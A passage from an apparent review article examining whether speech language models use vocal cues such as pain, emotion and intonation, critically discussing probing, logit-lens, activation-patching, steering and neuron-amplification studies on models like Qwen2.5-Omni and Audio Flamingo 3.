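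Emotion answers were also easy to disrupt. Removing 159 random directions reduced accuracy on MELD to about 19 per cent in both models, so Billa advises caution about the MELD results. Qwen2-Audio's large drop could mean that it uses pitch and loudness to judge emotion, or that almost any disturbance would have a similar effect. Removing two random directions, the same number as were removed for pitch and loudness, would help decide between these explanations.

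## Pain that only the voice reveals

Most of the emotional speech in these experiments came from actors or synthesisers, so its labels show what a voice was meant to express. Pain allows a different test, because researchers can cause it safely and ask the speaker how much it hurts. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested seven speech language models on recordings of people in pain. Its framework, HEAR, tests whether the models recognise pain from the voice, whether probes can recover it from the hidden states, whether the models can tell when a cue such as loudness changes, and whether they can infer pain from the same cues described in writing.

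### A hand in cold water

The recordings come from *TAME Pain* (Dao, Schneiders and colleagues, 2025), in which 51 people aged 18 to 35 read sentences from a screen while holding one hand in a tub of water. Each person did this twice in water at 0 to 4°C and twice at 34 to 37°C, for up to three minutes at a time. The sentences came from the Harvard sentences, a standard set for testing speech equipment, and were not about pain. After every few sentences, the screen showed "On a scale from 1 to 10, the pain I feel right now is", and the speaker completed the statement with a number.

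Dao and colleagues applied each rating to the sentences just before it. If the pain was still building, the earliest of those sentences got a rating that was too high. According to *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), 46.9 per cent of the clips have the lowest rating.

Li and colleagues kept the 4,658 clips without audible disturbances, of which 3,802 are neutral sentences and 856 are spoken ratings. They counted ratings of 1 to 3 as no pain and 4 to 10 as pain. For a second task, they divided the scale into mild (1 to 3), moderate (4 to 6) and severe (7 to 10).

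### Chance on the voice, near-perfect on the words

The results are in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent on pain against no pain and 33.3 per cent on the three levels. On the neutral sentences, the seven models scored between 48.1 and 50.2 per cent on the first task and between 32.8 and 33.7 per cent on the second. On the spoken ratings, they scored between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent across the two tasks.

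The prompt states which ratings count as pain, so with the spoken ratings a model only has to recognise a number and compare it with a threshold. The high scores on this task rule out missing audio, refusal to answer and misunderstanding of the format as explanations for the failure on neutral sentences.

Li and colleagues also tried to make the task easier in two ways. In the first, the model heard the same speaker read the same sentence twice, once in pain and once not, and had to choose the clip recorded in pain. In the second, it first received 20 labelled clips of the speaker. Neither change raised balanced accuracy by more than six points.

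The models mostly gave a default answer. Five of the seven answered "no pain" to almost every neutral sentence. OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85.0 per cent of the clips without pain, and its balanced accuracy implies that it did so for about 84 per cent of the painful ones. When given pairs of clips, it chose the second all 208 times. Scores for each option might have shown whether the models had some information about pain despite these defaults, but Li and colleagues recorded only the chosen letter.

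They also did not ask people to judge pain from these clips, so it is unclear how well a model should do. Reading aloud may conceal pain quite well. In *What can speech tell us about pain?*, Gonzales, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied painful heat to 25 adults and measured seven properties of their speech. None changed significantly while participants read a passage, although they spoke faster in a free monologue and more quietly when holding a vowel. A study of 25 people could easily miss small effects.

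### Probes that succeed near the input

The TAME-Pain recordings do contain some evidence of pain. Li and colleagues took 88 standard acoustic measurements of each clip and compared them with the pain ratings of 41 speakers. Loudness and how fast the spectrum changes had the strongest correlations with pain within speakers, both 0.41, compared with 0.16 for median pitch. They then used all 88 measurements to train a classifier based on decision trees and tested it on the other ten speakers.

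They trained probes on Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states using the same division of speakers. They used cross-validation on the training speakers to choose among 13 places in the model, from the encoder's input to the last language-model layer. The test speakers were not used in this choice, so it did not inflate the scores below, which are percentages.

| | Pain or no pain | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
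| Classifier on 88 measurements | 65.7 | 47.1 |
| Linear probe | 68.8 (block 1) | 45.0 (block 1) |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 67.1 (block 1) | 43.1 (input) |
| Recurrent probe | 74.1 (block 1) | 44.4 (input) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni's answers | 49.8 | 33.4 |

Every probe did best at the encoder's input or at the first of its 32 blocks. Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes pain, but success this early is better evidence that the recording contains cues to pain than that the model encodes them. Any system that receives the clip has the encoder's input, and the first block has hardly transformed the sound. The 74.1 per cent result also comes from a small neural network that processes the frames in order, with two convolutional layers followed by two recurrent ones. This network, when attached to the first block, is close to a pain detector trained from scratch on the spectrogram.

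The 88 measurements, which do not require a speech model, had already shown that the clips contain evidence of pain, and they gave the best result on the three levels. The comparison slightly favours them, because Li and colleagues normalised the measurements within each speaker, which gave the classifier a reference for how each test speaker usually sounds. The probes had no such reference. With only ten test speakers, differences of two or three points may mean little. An untrained encoder would be a more useful baseline, since Peng and Nuchged found that random layers preserve a good deal of information about emotion, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

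The probes may also have detected something other than pain. The cold and warm sessions were recorded separately at different tubs, each with its own water pump, and the pain occurred mainly in the cold sessions. A probe could therefore have learned the sound of a pump or how people sat at each tub. In *Pain Level Classification from Speech Using GRU-Mixer Architecture with Log-Mel Spectrogram Features*, Alhudhaif (2025) trained a recurrent network on TAME-Pain. It told cold from warm sessions (86.8 per cent) slightly better than pain from no pain (83.9 per cent).

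This does not prove that the network detected the tubs. Cold water may change the voice in ways that self-reported pain tracks only loosely. Both figures are also probably too high, because the test set was about a fifth of the entire collection and so seems to include spoken ratings. The article calls the split speaker-independent in some places but elsewhere mentions only balancing the classes. Any overlap in speakers between the training and test sets would matter, because Williams, Schneiders and colleagues found in a pilot study with the same procedure and 15 speakers, *Predicting Acute Pain Levels Implicitly from Vocal Features*, that their classifiers did not generalise well to people who were not in the training data.

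Li and colleagues held out whole speakers and removed clips with audible noise, although whoever marked the noisy clips knew the water temperature and the ratings. When they altered the test clips, increasing the energy at high frequencies shifted the recurrent probe's output towards pain, and lengthening the pauses shifted it towards no pain. If the probe had been using pump noise between the words, longer pauses should probably have had the opposite effect. But microphone position also affects the balance of high and low frequencies. Training and testing only on cold-water clips would be a better check, since the tub would be the same for both labels.

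### Does the information fade with depth?

After the first blocks, the probes' accuracy on neutral sentences declines steadily through the encoder and the language model. On spoken ratings, accuracy rises to almost 100 per cent within the encoder and stays there. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Kimi-Audio with linear probes. They suggest that training for transcription causes the encoder to lose acoustic detail as it gains information about the words. Both models' encoders started as Whisper-large-v3, so the pattern may be specific to Whisper-based encoders.

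If information about pain is gradually lost before the model answers, that would explain some of the probe-prompt gap, and the usual way of measuring the gap would overstate the language model's share of it. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers score 49.8 per cent, 24 points below the 74.1 per cent scored by a probe on the first encoder block, but the language model never receives that block's output. A probe at the projector would be a fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller.

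Probe accuracy can decline even if the information remains, because later layers may contain it in a form that a probe cannot learn from about 3,000 training clips. The decline also differs between features of the voice. In the same model, Koduru and colleagues' probes for speaking style lost only about eight points between the first and last language-model layers.

To trace individual cues, Li and colleagues trained a linear regression at each layer to predict the acoustic measurements. They report $R^2$, the share of a measurement's variance that the regression explains in the test speakers. For most cues, $R^2$ fell in deeper layers. Voice quality and pitch variability were hard to recover at any layer, even though both change with pain. But $R^2$ for pitch level was still about 0.5 in the last language-model layers.

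### Pitch that a probe can recover and the model cannot report

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models could use such cues in their answers. They took 100 neutral sentences, made one version of each with the pitch raised by eight semitones and another with it lowered by eight, and asked the models which clip had the higher mean pitch. They ran similar tests for loudness, spectral tilt (how bright or sharp the voice sounds), and the variation of pitch and loudness over time. Three listeners answered correctly 98.7 per cent of the time on a sample of the pairs. Qwen2.5-Omni was right about pitch for 60 of the 100 pairs, not significantly better than guessing.

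Pitch was still decodable at the end of the model, so fading with depth cannot easily explain this result. This makes it better evidence than the pain probes that the model fails to use available information. But Li and colleagues do not say whether they removed differences between speakers before computing $R^2$. If they did not, much of the 0.5 could come from telling men's voices from women's. Even such a rough estimate should be enough for this test, since 16 semitones is more than an octave. However, they trained the regression on natural speech and do not report applying it to the altered clips. Doing so would show whether the hidden states put each pair in the right order.

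Qwen2.5-Omni may also have trouble comparing any two clips. It judged loudness correctly only 52 per cent of the time, even when the clips differed by 40 decibels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether every model can keep separate recordings apart. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using one recording per question to test 36 systems on 12 physical properties of sound, including pitch and loudness. Half of the questions concern a single clip, and half concern two clips joined together. Most systems scored close to chance, with no consistent advantage for either format, so the use of separate recordings is unlikely to be the whole problem. Linear probes on the systems' audio encoders scored 60 per cent or more, against 50 for guessing, a modest margin that still suggests the encoders hold some information missing from the systems'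 answers.

Some newer models are much better at pitch. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5 Omni Plus correctly named 91.6 per cent of single musical notes and scored 86.5 per cent on listing the notes of a sequence in order. But it correctly identified the higher of two notes only 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 98.5 per cent for a conventional pitch-tracking program. If the model can name both notes, it has the information it needs to compare them, so its errors in the comparison probably arise after it has recognised the pitches.

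### Noticing a cue without inferring pain

In HEAR's test, three of the seven models could detect most of the altered cues. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 per cent on pitch, 96 on loudness and 93 on spectral tilt. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 90 and 92 per cent on these cues, and Qwen3-Omni between 83 and 95. All three did badly on variation in loudness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 38 per cent and Qwen3-Omni 36, both significantly below the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing. These two models must therefore have detected some difference between the clips, but they tended to associate it with the wrong answer.

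Despite these abilities, none of the three could infer pain from the neutral sentences. Li and colleagues conclude that this failure reflects a deficit in reasoning over audio, not just in perception. But the altered clips in the test differed by 16 semitones and 40 decibels, far more than natural clips do. In the study's data, one standard deviation of a speaker's natural variation is about one semitone of pitch and 1.5 decibels of loudness. Based on how pitch and loudness correlate with pain, the expected change when a speaker's pain rises by one standard deviation is roughly 0.16 semitones and 0.6 decibels.

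A model could pass this test and still be unable to detect the changes that accompany pain. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on HEAR's pitch pairs, but it identified the higher of two notes only 71.2 per cent of the time in the test by Liessens Dujardin and colleagues. A more direct test would ask Gemini which clip in each natural pain pair is louder or higher in pitch. If it could do that and still not identify the painful clip, the problem would clearly be in its reasoning.

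### Writing the cues into the prompt

After each clip, Li and colleagues listed eight acoustic measurements as text, including median pitch, mean loudness and spectral tilt, so that the models did not have to extract them from the audio. They defined each measurement in the prompt but did not indicate whether pain raises or lowers it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the models chose the painful clip.

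| Model | Audio | Audio and written cues | Written cues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime-mini | 48.6 | 66.3 | 77.4 |
| gpt-realtime | 50.0 | 53.8 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40.9 | 71.6 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.4 | 82.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.5 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.9 | 69.7 | 76.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 49.0 | 68.3 | – |

The largest gain was 32.2 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it also had the transcripts. The models evidently have some information about how pain affects the voice, since they had to work out which way each measurement should change. A lack of that information therefore does not fully explain their failure on audio. All six models that accept text without audio did better with the numbers alone than with the numbers and the recording, so the numbers do not seem to help them use the recording. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's representation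 of the audio can conflict with the written values.

But these gains do not show whether the models fail to detect the natural cues or detect them without using them, because the written values would help in either case. The prompt also directs the model to the properties that matter, since Li and colleagues chose the eight measurements for their correlation with pain. A prompt that named the same properties without their values would show how much of the gain comes from this hint. Weak reasoning is probably also part of the problem for Qwen2.5-Omni, which reached only 64.9 per cent even when given the values.

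The written cues helped less in other versions of the task. They added at most 15.2 points when the model had to distinguish pain from no pain with 20 examples, and at most 6.9 points when it had to choose among three levels with a mild clip for reference. With a single neutral sentence and no reference, they made almost no difference.

The measurements also did not help with spoken ratings, where accuracy was already close to its maximum, and they lowered accuracy on the three levels by up to 5.3 points. When the models received only the measurements of the clips with spoken ratings, without the audio or the words, their accuracy fell to about chance. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that the high scores on spoken ratings come from the words alone. The drop may also reflect how little a raw measurement means on its own. A median pitch of 35 semitones above 27.5 hertz is about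 208 hertz, which could be a woman speaking normally or a man whose voice has risen sharply.

Li and colleagues propose giving values relative to each speaker's usual voice instead. *Beyond Text* (2026) does something close to this for emotion in dialogue. It describes volume, pitch and speaking rate on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on where a clip falls in the distribution of measurements, so the language model does not have to interpret raw numbers.

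Written cues can help with emotion as well as pain, but less reliably. Li and colleagues tested them on the neutral sentences in LISTEN, the benchmark by Chen, Guo and colleagues, and gave the models a neutral recording for comparison. When the models received audio without a transcript, the cues raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 28.8 to 35.9 per cent, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 28.2 to 27.1 per cent.

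## Changing the hidden state to see whether the answer follows

Giving a model written measurements of a voice can improve its answers, but does not show whether the model was already using what it heard. Researchers can test this more directly with an intervention, changing a hidden state while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes. Peng and Nuchged did this with four speech language models in *Represented but Ignored*, after taking a series of measurements to locate where each model goes wrong.

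### The same words in different voices

The models are Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which uses Llama 3.1 as its language model. For questions and statements, Peng and Nuchged took 430 clips from the IViE collection, in which 72 speakers of six UK dialects read three sentences both ways. "He is on the lilo" and "You remembered the lillies" have the same words in both versions. The third sentence changes from "We live in Ealing" to "You live in Ealing?", so in about a third of the clips the pronoun is enough to tell a question from a statement.

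The emotional clips are happy, sad, angry or neutral. CREMA-D supplies 4,348 of them and VESUS 10,073, and in both collections actors repeat the same sentences in different emotions. DeSTA2.5-Audio had already been trained on CREMA-D, so Peng and Nuchged left out that pair, leaving 11 pairs of model and collection.

They distinguish three types of failure:

- **Not perceived:** the evidence disappears before it reaches the language model.
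- **Misinterpreted:** the evidence reaches the language model, which does not turn it into the right category.
- **Represented but underused:** the late layers contain the right category, but the answers express it only in part.

### From the encoder to the answer position

To test for the first failure, they compare a linear probe at the projector with the same probe on a randomly initialised encoder. If the probe does no better on the trained model, they judge that it has not perceived the cue.

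They then apply the logit lens at the answer position. For questions and statements, it compares the scores $z_v$ of two groups of tokens:

$$m=\log\sum_{v\in V_+}e^{z_v}-\log\sum_{v\in V_-}e^{z_v}.$$

$V_+$ includes "question", "asking" and the question mark, and $V_-$ includes "statement" and the full stop. The value $m$ is the log-odds of "question" over "statement". Peng and Nuchged use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well $m$ separates questions from statements. The AUC is the probability that a random question gets a higher $m$ than a random statement. Guessing gives 0.5, and they require at least 0.75 to confirm that a layer represents the category. The layer with the highest AUC, which they call $L^*$, is near the end of the network, for example layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni.

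On VESUS, the peak was 0.84 for Audio Flamingo 3, 0.81 for DeSTA2.5-Audio, 0.63 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.56 for Phi-4. Qwen2.5-Omni's projector probe had done well on these clips, so Peng and Nuchged classed this case as partial misinterpretation. This classification is tentative because the lens can understate what a layer contains.

### Usable information in bits

They also measure how much a linear probe can learn from the states at $L^*$. The measure, *predictive V-information*, comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. If $X$ is the hidden state, $Y$ the label and $\mathcal V$ the set of permitted predictors, it is

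$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

The second line is the lowest average surprise that any permitted predictor can achieve, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the same quantity for a predictor that is not given the hidden state. With four equally common emotions, that predictor gives each a probability of 1/4, for a surprise of 2 bits. A probe that always gave the true emotion a probability of 1/2 would reduce the surprise to 1 bit, so the state would contain 1 bit of usable information. Audio Flamingo 3's hidden state contains 1.55 bits of usable information on VESUS, the same amount as if a probe always gave the true emotion a probability of 73 per cent.

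How much usable information a representation contains depends on which predictors are permitted. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decrypting the message creates usable information without adding any Shannon information. Similarly, later layers of a network can make an attribute easier for a linear probe to recover.

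On CREMA-D, the late states contained 1.75 bits in Audio Flamingo 3, 1.56 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.93 in Phi-4. For questions and statements, where the maximum is 1 bit, the figures were 1.00 in DeSTA2.5-Audio, 0.41 in Phi-4, 0.32 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.23 in Audio Flamingo 3. The last figure has a margin of error of 0.28, so it could be zero.

### From a bare transcript to a written cue

Peng and Nuchged measure how much of this information the answers express by asking each model the same question with the transcript alone, with the recording, and with the transcript plus a written cue, such as "The speaker says (with anger)". They score the answers by *macro recall*, another name for balanced accuracy. The *recovery percentage* places the score for the recording on a scale between the scores for the transcript alone and the transcript with the cue.

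On ESD, a further emotion collection that they used as a check, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.207 from the transcript, 0.680 from the recording and 0.991 with the cue:

$$\frac{0.680-0.207}{0.991-0.207}=0.60 .$$

It therefore recovered 60 per cent of the range. The bottom of this scale is suspiciously low. ESD has the same sentences in all four emotions, so a model that read only the transcript and always named one of the four would be right exactly a quarter of the time. A score of 0.207 implies that about 17 per cent of the replies named none of them. Part of any recovery can therefore come from the model giving valid answers more often. Phi-4 rose from 0.128 to 0.266 on ESD, which counts as 17 per cent recovery, but guessing among the four emotions would have counted as 15 per cent.

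The top of the scale is also hard to interpret. Peng and Nuchged call it a practical upper bound on how a model responds to an explicit cue in words, not a true ceiling on what it could do with audio. They add that a model would produce the same pattern of scores if it systematically gave words more weight than the voice. The written cue also states the answer, whereas some recordings may be ambiguous to any listener.

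Using a probe's accuracy as the upper limit can change the recovery figure considerably. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 57 per cent on the VESUS recordings, a recovery of 43 per cent. The probe at its projector classified 69 per cent of clips correctly. On a scale from 25 per cent, the score for guessing, to 69 per cent, the model's recovery would be 73 per cent.

### Seven verdicts of underuse

The table shows the two probe accuracies, the recovery percentage and the verdict for each case. All the figures are percentages.

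| Recordings | Model | Projector probe | Untrained network | Recovery | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IViE | Qwen2.5-Omni | 81 | 55 | 36 | Underused |
| IViE | Phi-4 | 79 | 58 | 31 | Underused |
| IViE | Audio Flamingo 3 | 71 | 52 | 30 | Underused |
| IViE | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 76 | 51 | 0 | Underused |
| CREMA-D | Qwen2.5-Omni | 88 | 60 | 48 | Underused |
| CREMA-D | Phi-4 | 54 | 60 | 23 | Not perceived |
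| CREMA-D | Audio Flamingo 3 | 92 | 57 | 92 | Close to written cue |
| VESUS | Qwen2.5-Omni | 71 | 42 | 24 | Partly misinterpreted |
| VESUS | Phi-4 | 42 | 43 | 16 | Not perceived |
| VESUS | Audio Flamingo 3 | 69 | 38 | 43 | Underused |
| VESUS | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 72 | 40 | 59 | Underused |

Phi-4's "not perceived" verdict on CREMA-D is hard to reconcile with the 0.93 bits in its late states. If the model learns about the voice only through the projector, this information must have passed through it. The probe at the projector reads only an average over time, while the language model can use the whole sequence and make the emotion easier to recover. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, recovered the emotion from Phi-4's answer position for 72.2 per cent of CREMA-D clips, so the verdict is probably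 wrong.

DeSTA2.5-Audio on IViE is the clearest case of underuse. It answered "statement" to every clip unless the cue was in writing, although its late states separated questions from statements perfectly. That is surprising, because a probe at the projector was right for only 76 per cent of clips. Punctuation may explain the difference. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an option that passes Whisper's transcript to the language model along with the audio vectors. If Peng and Nuchged used it, a rising "He is on the lilo" could have arrived with a question mark, which Whisper's decoder would have added based on the voice.

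### Three ways to edit a state

All three interventions change the hidden state only at the answer position at $L^*$. Peng and Nuchged split the emotions into two contrasts, happy against sad and angry against neutral. Adding a third contrast, questions against statements, gives 18 combinations of model and contrast, again excluding DeSTA2.5-Audio on CREMA-D.

*Direction injection* uses the difference between the average states of two classes. For angry and neutral clips, these averages are $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, and the edit is

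$$d=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha d .$$

The averages come from separate clips, and the strength $\alpha$ is varied. The slope measures how much the log-odds rise for each unit of $\alpha$. All 18 slopes were positive, from 0.29 for DeSTA2.5-Audio on questions to 3.20 for Audio Flamingo 3 on happy and sad clips in CREMA-D. In Qwen2.5-Omni, recall for angry CREMA-D clips (the share it labelled angry) rose from 0.366 without the edit to 0.759 at $\alpha=1$ and 1.000 at $\alpha=2$. Recall reached 1.000 in 15 of the 18 combinations by $\alpha=8$.

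*Activation patching* uses a real state instead of an average. The model processes a donor clip $A$ up to $L^*$, and its state there replaces that of a matched clip $B$ from the opposite class:

$$h_B^{L^*}\leftarrow h_A^{L^*}.$$

The rest of $B$'s run continues as usual. On VESUS, replacing a neutral clip's hidden state with an angry clip's raised Qwen2.5-Omni's log-odds of "angry" by 1.3, and the reverse swap lowered them by 1.3. Every swap moved the log-odds in the predicted direction. Swaps at the first layer, tested in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4, had almost no effect.

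The last method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Here, it uses 64 features at a time from a dictionary of between 24,576 and 32,768:

$$f=\mathrm{TopK}_{64}(W_{\rm enc}h+b_{\rm enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\rm dec}f+b_{\rm dec}.$$

Peng and Nuchged estimate each feature's influence on the log-odds by multiplying its activation by the corresponding gradient. They then take the smallest set $S$ that accounts for 95 per cent of the total influence, which contains between 33 and 102 features. For each feature $j$ in $S$, they make the edit

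$$\tilde f_j=f_j+\alpha(\mu^+_{{\rm act},j}-\mu^-_{{\rm act},j}),$$

where the two averages are the feature's mean activations in each class. They rebuild the state from the edited features and put it back in the model. This clamping drove the model towards the intended class in 17 of the 18 combinations. DeSTA2.5-Audio's recall for questions rose from 0.028 to 1.000, although direction injection had left it at zero at every strength.

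This success is less surprising given that the clamped features were chosen for their high estimated influence on the answer. Clamping the same number of random features would show how much the selection matters. Rebuilding the state with the autoencoder seems to disturb the model even without clamping. Qwen2.5-Omni's recall for questions was 0.138 without any edit in the direction-injection test, but 0.465 after the autoencoder rebuilt the states.

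Some of the features track loudness. For angry and neutral CREMA-D clips in Qwen2.5-Omni, the three most influential features correlated with average loudness at between −0.67 and −0.72. On VESUS, the correlations were only about −0.3. An edit towards "angry" may therefore partly be an edit towards "loud", at least on CREMA-D.

### Why the predicted direction was likely

Peng and Nuchged conclude that the edits are strong evidence against the idea that an outside probe can read the signal at $L^*$ but the signal doesn't influence the answer. This is reasonable, but they chose $L^*$ because the logit lens worked best there. A lens that separates angry from neutral clips usually gives the angry ones higher average log-odds. Adding $d$ then raises the lens's log-odds, and the final log-odds should rise too unless the few remaining layers cancel the change.

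*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that, across 24 pairs of categories in text models, the logit lens's peak accuracy correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of adding a class-mean direction. The positive slopes therefore show that the last layers preserve the signal, but not that the model needed an edit to use it.

The result of patching so late is also fairly predictable, because with only a few layers left, the transplanted state largely determines the output. Clip $B$ should therefore get roughly the log-odds that the model would have given clip $A$. The shift is then the difference between the two clips' unpatched log-odds, which explains why the reverse swap gives about the same number with the opposite sign.

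Replacing a statement's hidden state with a question's raised DeSTA2.5-Audio's log-odds of answering "question" by 7.15, and the reverse swap lowered them by 7.60. The unedited model therefore probably gave "question" much higher log-odds for questions than for statements, but not high enough to overcome a strong bias toward "statement". If so, intonation did affect the option scores, and "ignored" is accurate only for the final choice.

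The small effect of direction injection in this model is puzzling. Averaged over matched pairs, patching moves a statement's state by approximately $d$, as injection does at $\alpha=1$. Patching and injection have similar effects for Qwen2.5-Omni on questions (1.15 and 1.34), but very different ones for DeSTA2.5-Audio (7.15 and 0.29). Peng and Nuchged attribute the failed injection to a slope too small to overcome the preference for "statement", but this does not explain why the slope is so small. DeSTA2.5-Audio's last layers may respond strongly non-linearly, or the two experiments may differ in some detail.

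### A push towards "angry" is not a correction

Direction injection adds the same vector to every state, including those of neutral clips. With a large enough $\alpha$, a model could label every clip angry, which would give perfect recall for angry clips but misclassify every neutral one. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that some clips of the other class cross the boundary, and they describe the recovery as a directional bias rather than a selective return of the correct answer. Their tables give recall only for the class they push the states towards.

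The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the edit would make Qwen2.5-Omni call neutral CREMA-D clips angry. The estimate assumes that the log-odds of "angry" follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes. A slope of 2.01 and the rise in recall from 0.366 to 0.759 would then put the average angry clip at about −0.7 before the edit, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The patching shift of 3.4 would put the average neutral clip at about −4. At $\alpha=2$, the log-odds of every clip rise by about 4, which moves the average neutral clip to the decision boundary, so the model would call about half of the neutral clips angry.

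By the same estimate, $\alpha=1$ would mislabel only about 15 per cent of neutral clips, and balanced accuracy would rise from about 67 to 81 per cent, then fall to about 75 per cent at $\alpha=2$. A moderate $\alpha$ may therefore help by offsetting the model's bias towards "neutral". But moving the threshold on the model's existing log-odds could have a similar benefit without changing any hidden state.

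Selective correction would be stronger evidence that the model can use what it represents. This means applying one procedure to every clip, without knowing its label, and raising recall for both classes. In these experiments, the researchers choose the direction of the push or the class of the donor, so they supply the answer that the model is supposed to recover. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers must also choose the emotion when they amplify the neurons linked to it. Amplifying neurons without choosing an emotion avoids this problem, but neurons for different emotions may then interfere with one another.

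Improving net accuracy by editing the hidden state is harder. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) trained a probe to detect one kind of reasoning failure in a text model that answered medical questions. The probe was right 71.6 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for always choosing the more common class. Yet steering the model with fixed edits left its accuracy essentially unchanged across 29 settings.

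Large edits can also create states that the model would never produce by itself. For Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, $d$ is about 19 per cent as long as a typical state, so the edit is 37 per cent as long at $\alpha=2$ and longer than the state at $\alpha=8$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows with synthetic examples that such states can activate hidden pathways whose effects seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that patching only part of a state can have a similar effect, although *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes a dispute about how common this is. Peng and Nuchged's patching is less vulnerable because it transplants a whole, naturally occurring state. They also warn that $\alpha$ does not measure how strongly the unedited model suppresses the voice.

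In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose using separate probes to measure an edit's *completeness* (whether it fully changed the intended property) and *selectivity* (whether it left other properties alone). Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense. Canby, Davies and colleagues found a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity in the methods they tested on BERT. For the push towards "angry", the selectivity check could test whether probes still recovered the speaker's sex and the words as well as before.

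### Amplifying neurons in the encoder

A method that does not need to know the right answer would come closer to selective correction. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Side Neuron Identification and Amplification for Acoustic Perception in Large Audio-Language Models*, developed one for the audio encoder. They run each clip through the encoder, then run random noise of the same length and similar volume. Each neuron $i$ gets the score

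$$s_i=\max_t a_i^{\rm real}(t)-\max_t a_i^{\rm noise}(t),$$

where $a_i(t)$ is its activation at time $t$. They then multiply the activations of the 50 to 200 highest-scoring neurons by a factor of 12 or 16, depending on the model, and let the language model answer as usual.

They tested this on VoxParadox, the benchmark in which speakers make false claims about their own voices. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the voice. The last column shows the results of applying the same method to neurons in the language model instead.

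| Model | Original | Encoder neurons | Random encoder neurons | Language-model neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 13.1 | 38.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.6 | 29.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 21.2 | 30.9 | 24.6 | 21.4 |

Amplifying a whole encoder layer did not help either, so the choice of neurons matters. Huang and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the right place to intervene. This is compatible with Peng and Nuchged's view that the recurring problem is how models use tone of voice, not how they detect it, because strengthening a signal early can help a later stage that gives it too little weight. The lack of improvement in the language-model test does not contradict Peng and Nuchged's results either, because that test amplified neurons at the audio positions, while they edited the answer position.

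The higher scores may not come from better use of vocal cues. Guessing would give the answer that matches the voice about 27.5 per cent of the time on VoxParadox, close to the new scores of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Speech differs from noise in its words as well as its tone, so the selected neurons may help to encode the words. Multiplying their activations could garble the false claims, much as playing the clips backwards did, and reversal had raised Audio Flamingo 3's score to the same 38.8 per cent.

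The results for individual tasks are mixed. Audio Flamingo 3 rose from 15 to 83 per cent on the speaker's sex and from 14 to 56.5 per cent on emotion, both well above chance. But it stayed below 25 per cent, about the chance level, on pitch, volume, speed and vocal range. Qwen2.5-Omni reached only 42 per cent on sex, where chance is 50 per cent, and Kimi-Audio's score on emotion fell from 83.5 to 18 per cent.

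The version of Audio Flamingo 3 that Pang and colleagues repaired is a better test, because it already relied mostly on the voice. Amplification raised its average from 70.5 to 75.0 per cent, but nearly all the gain came from intonation, which rose from 15.5 to 56.0 per cent. Asking the models to transcribe the clips during amplification would show whether they could still recognise the words. If they could, garbled words could not explain the gains on sex and emotion.

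## Splitting the loss between hidden state and answer

Editing a hidden state can show that the answer depends on it, but doesn't measure how much of the information in an unedited state the model loses when it answers. Peng and Nuchged measured this loss in the paper where they recovered emotion from Phi-4's answer position, a companion to the study that introduced those edits. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Phi-4 on happy, sad, angry and neutral clips, 4,900 from CREMA-D and 10,073 from VESUS. For each clip, they asked a multiple-choice question in four versions, rotating the emotions through the letters A to D.

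### Four accuracies at one token

The researchers took four measurements at the first token of the answer:

- **Emitted answer** ($A_{\rm gen}$): how often the letter that the model writes is correct. A reply without a valid letter counts as wrong.
- **Highest option score** ($A_{\rm opt}$): how often the correct letter has the highest score of the four.
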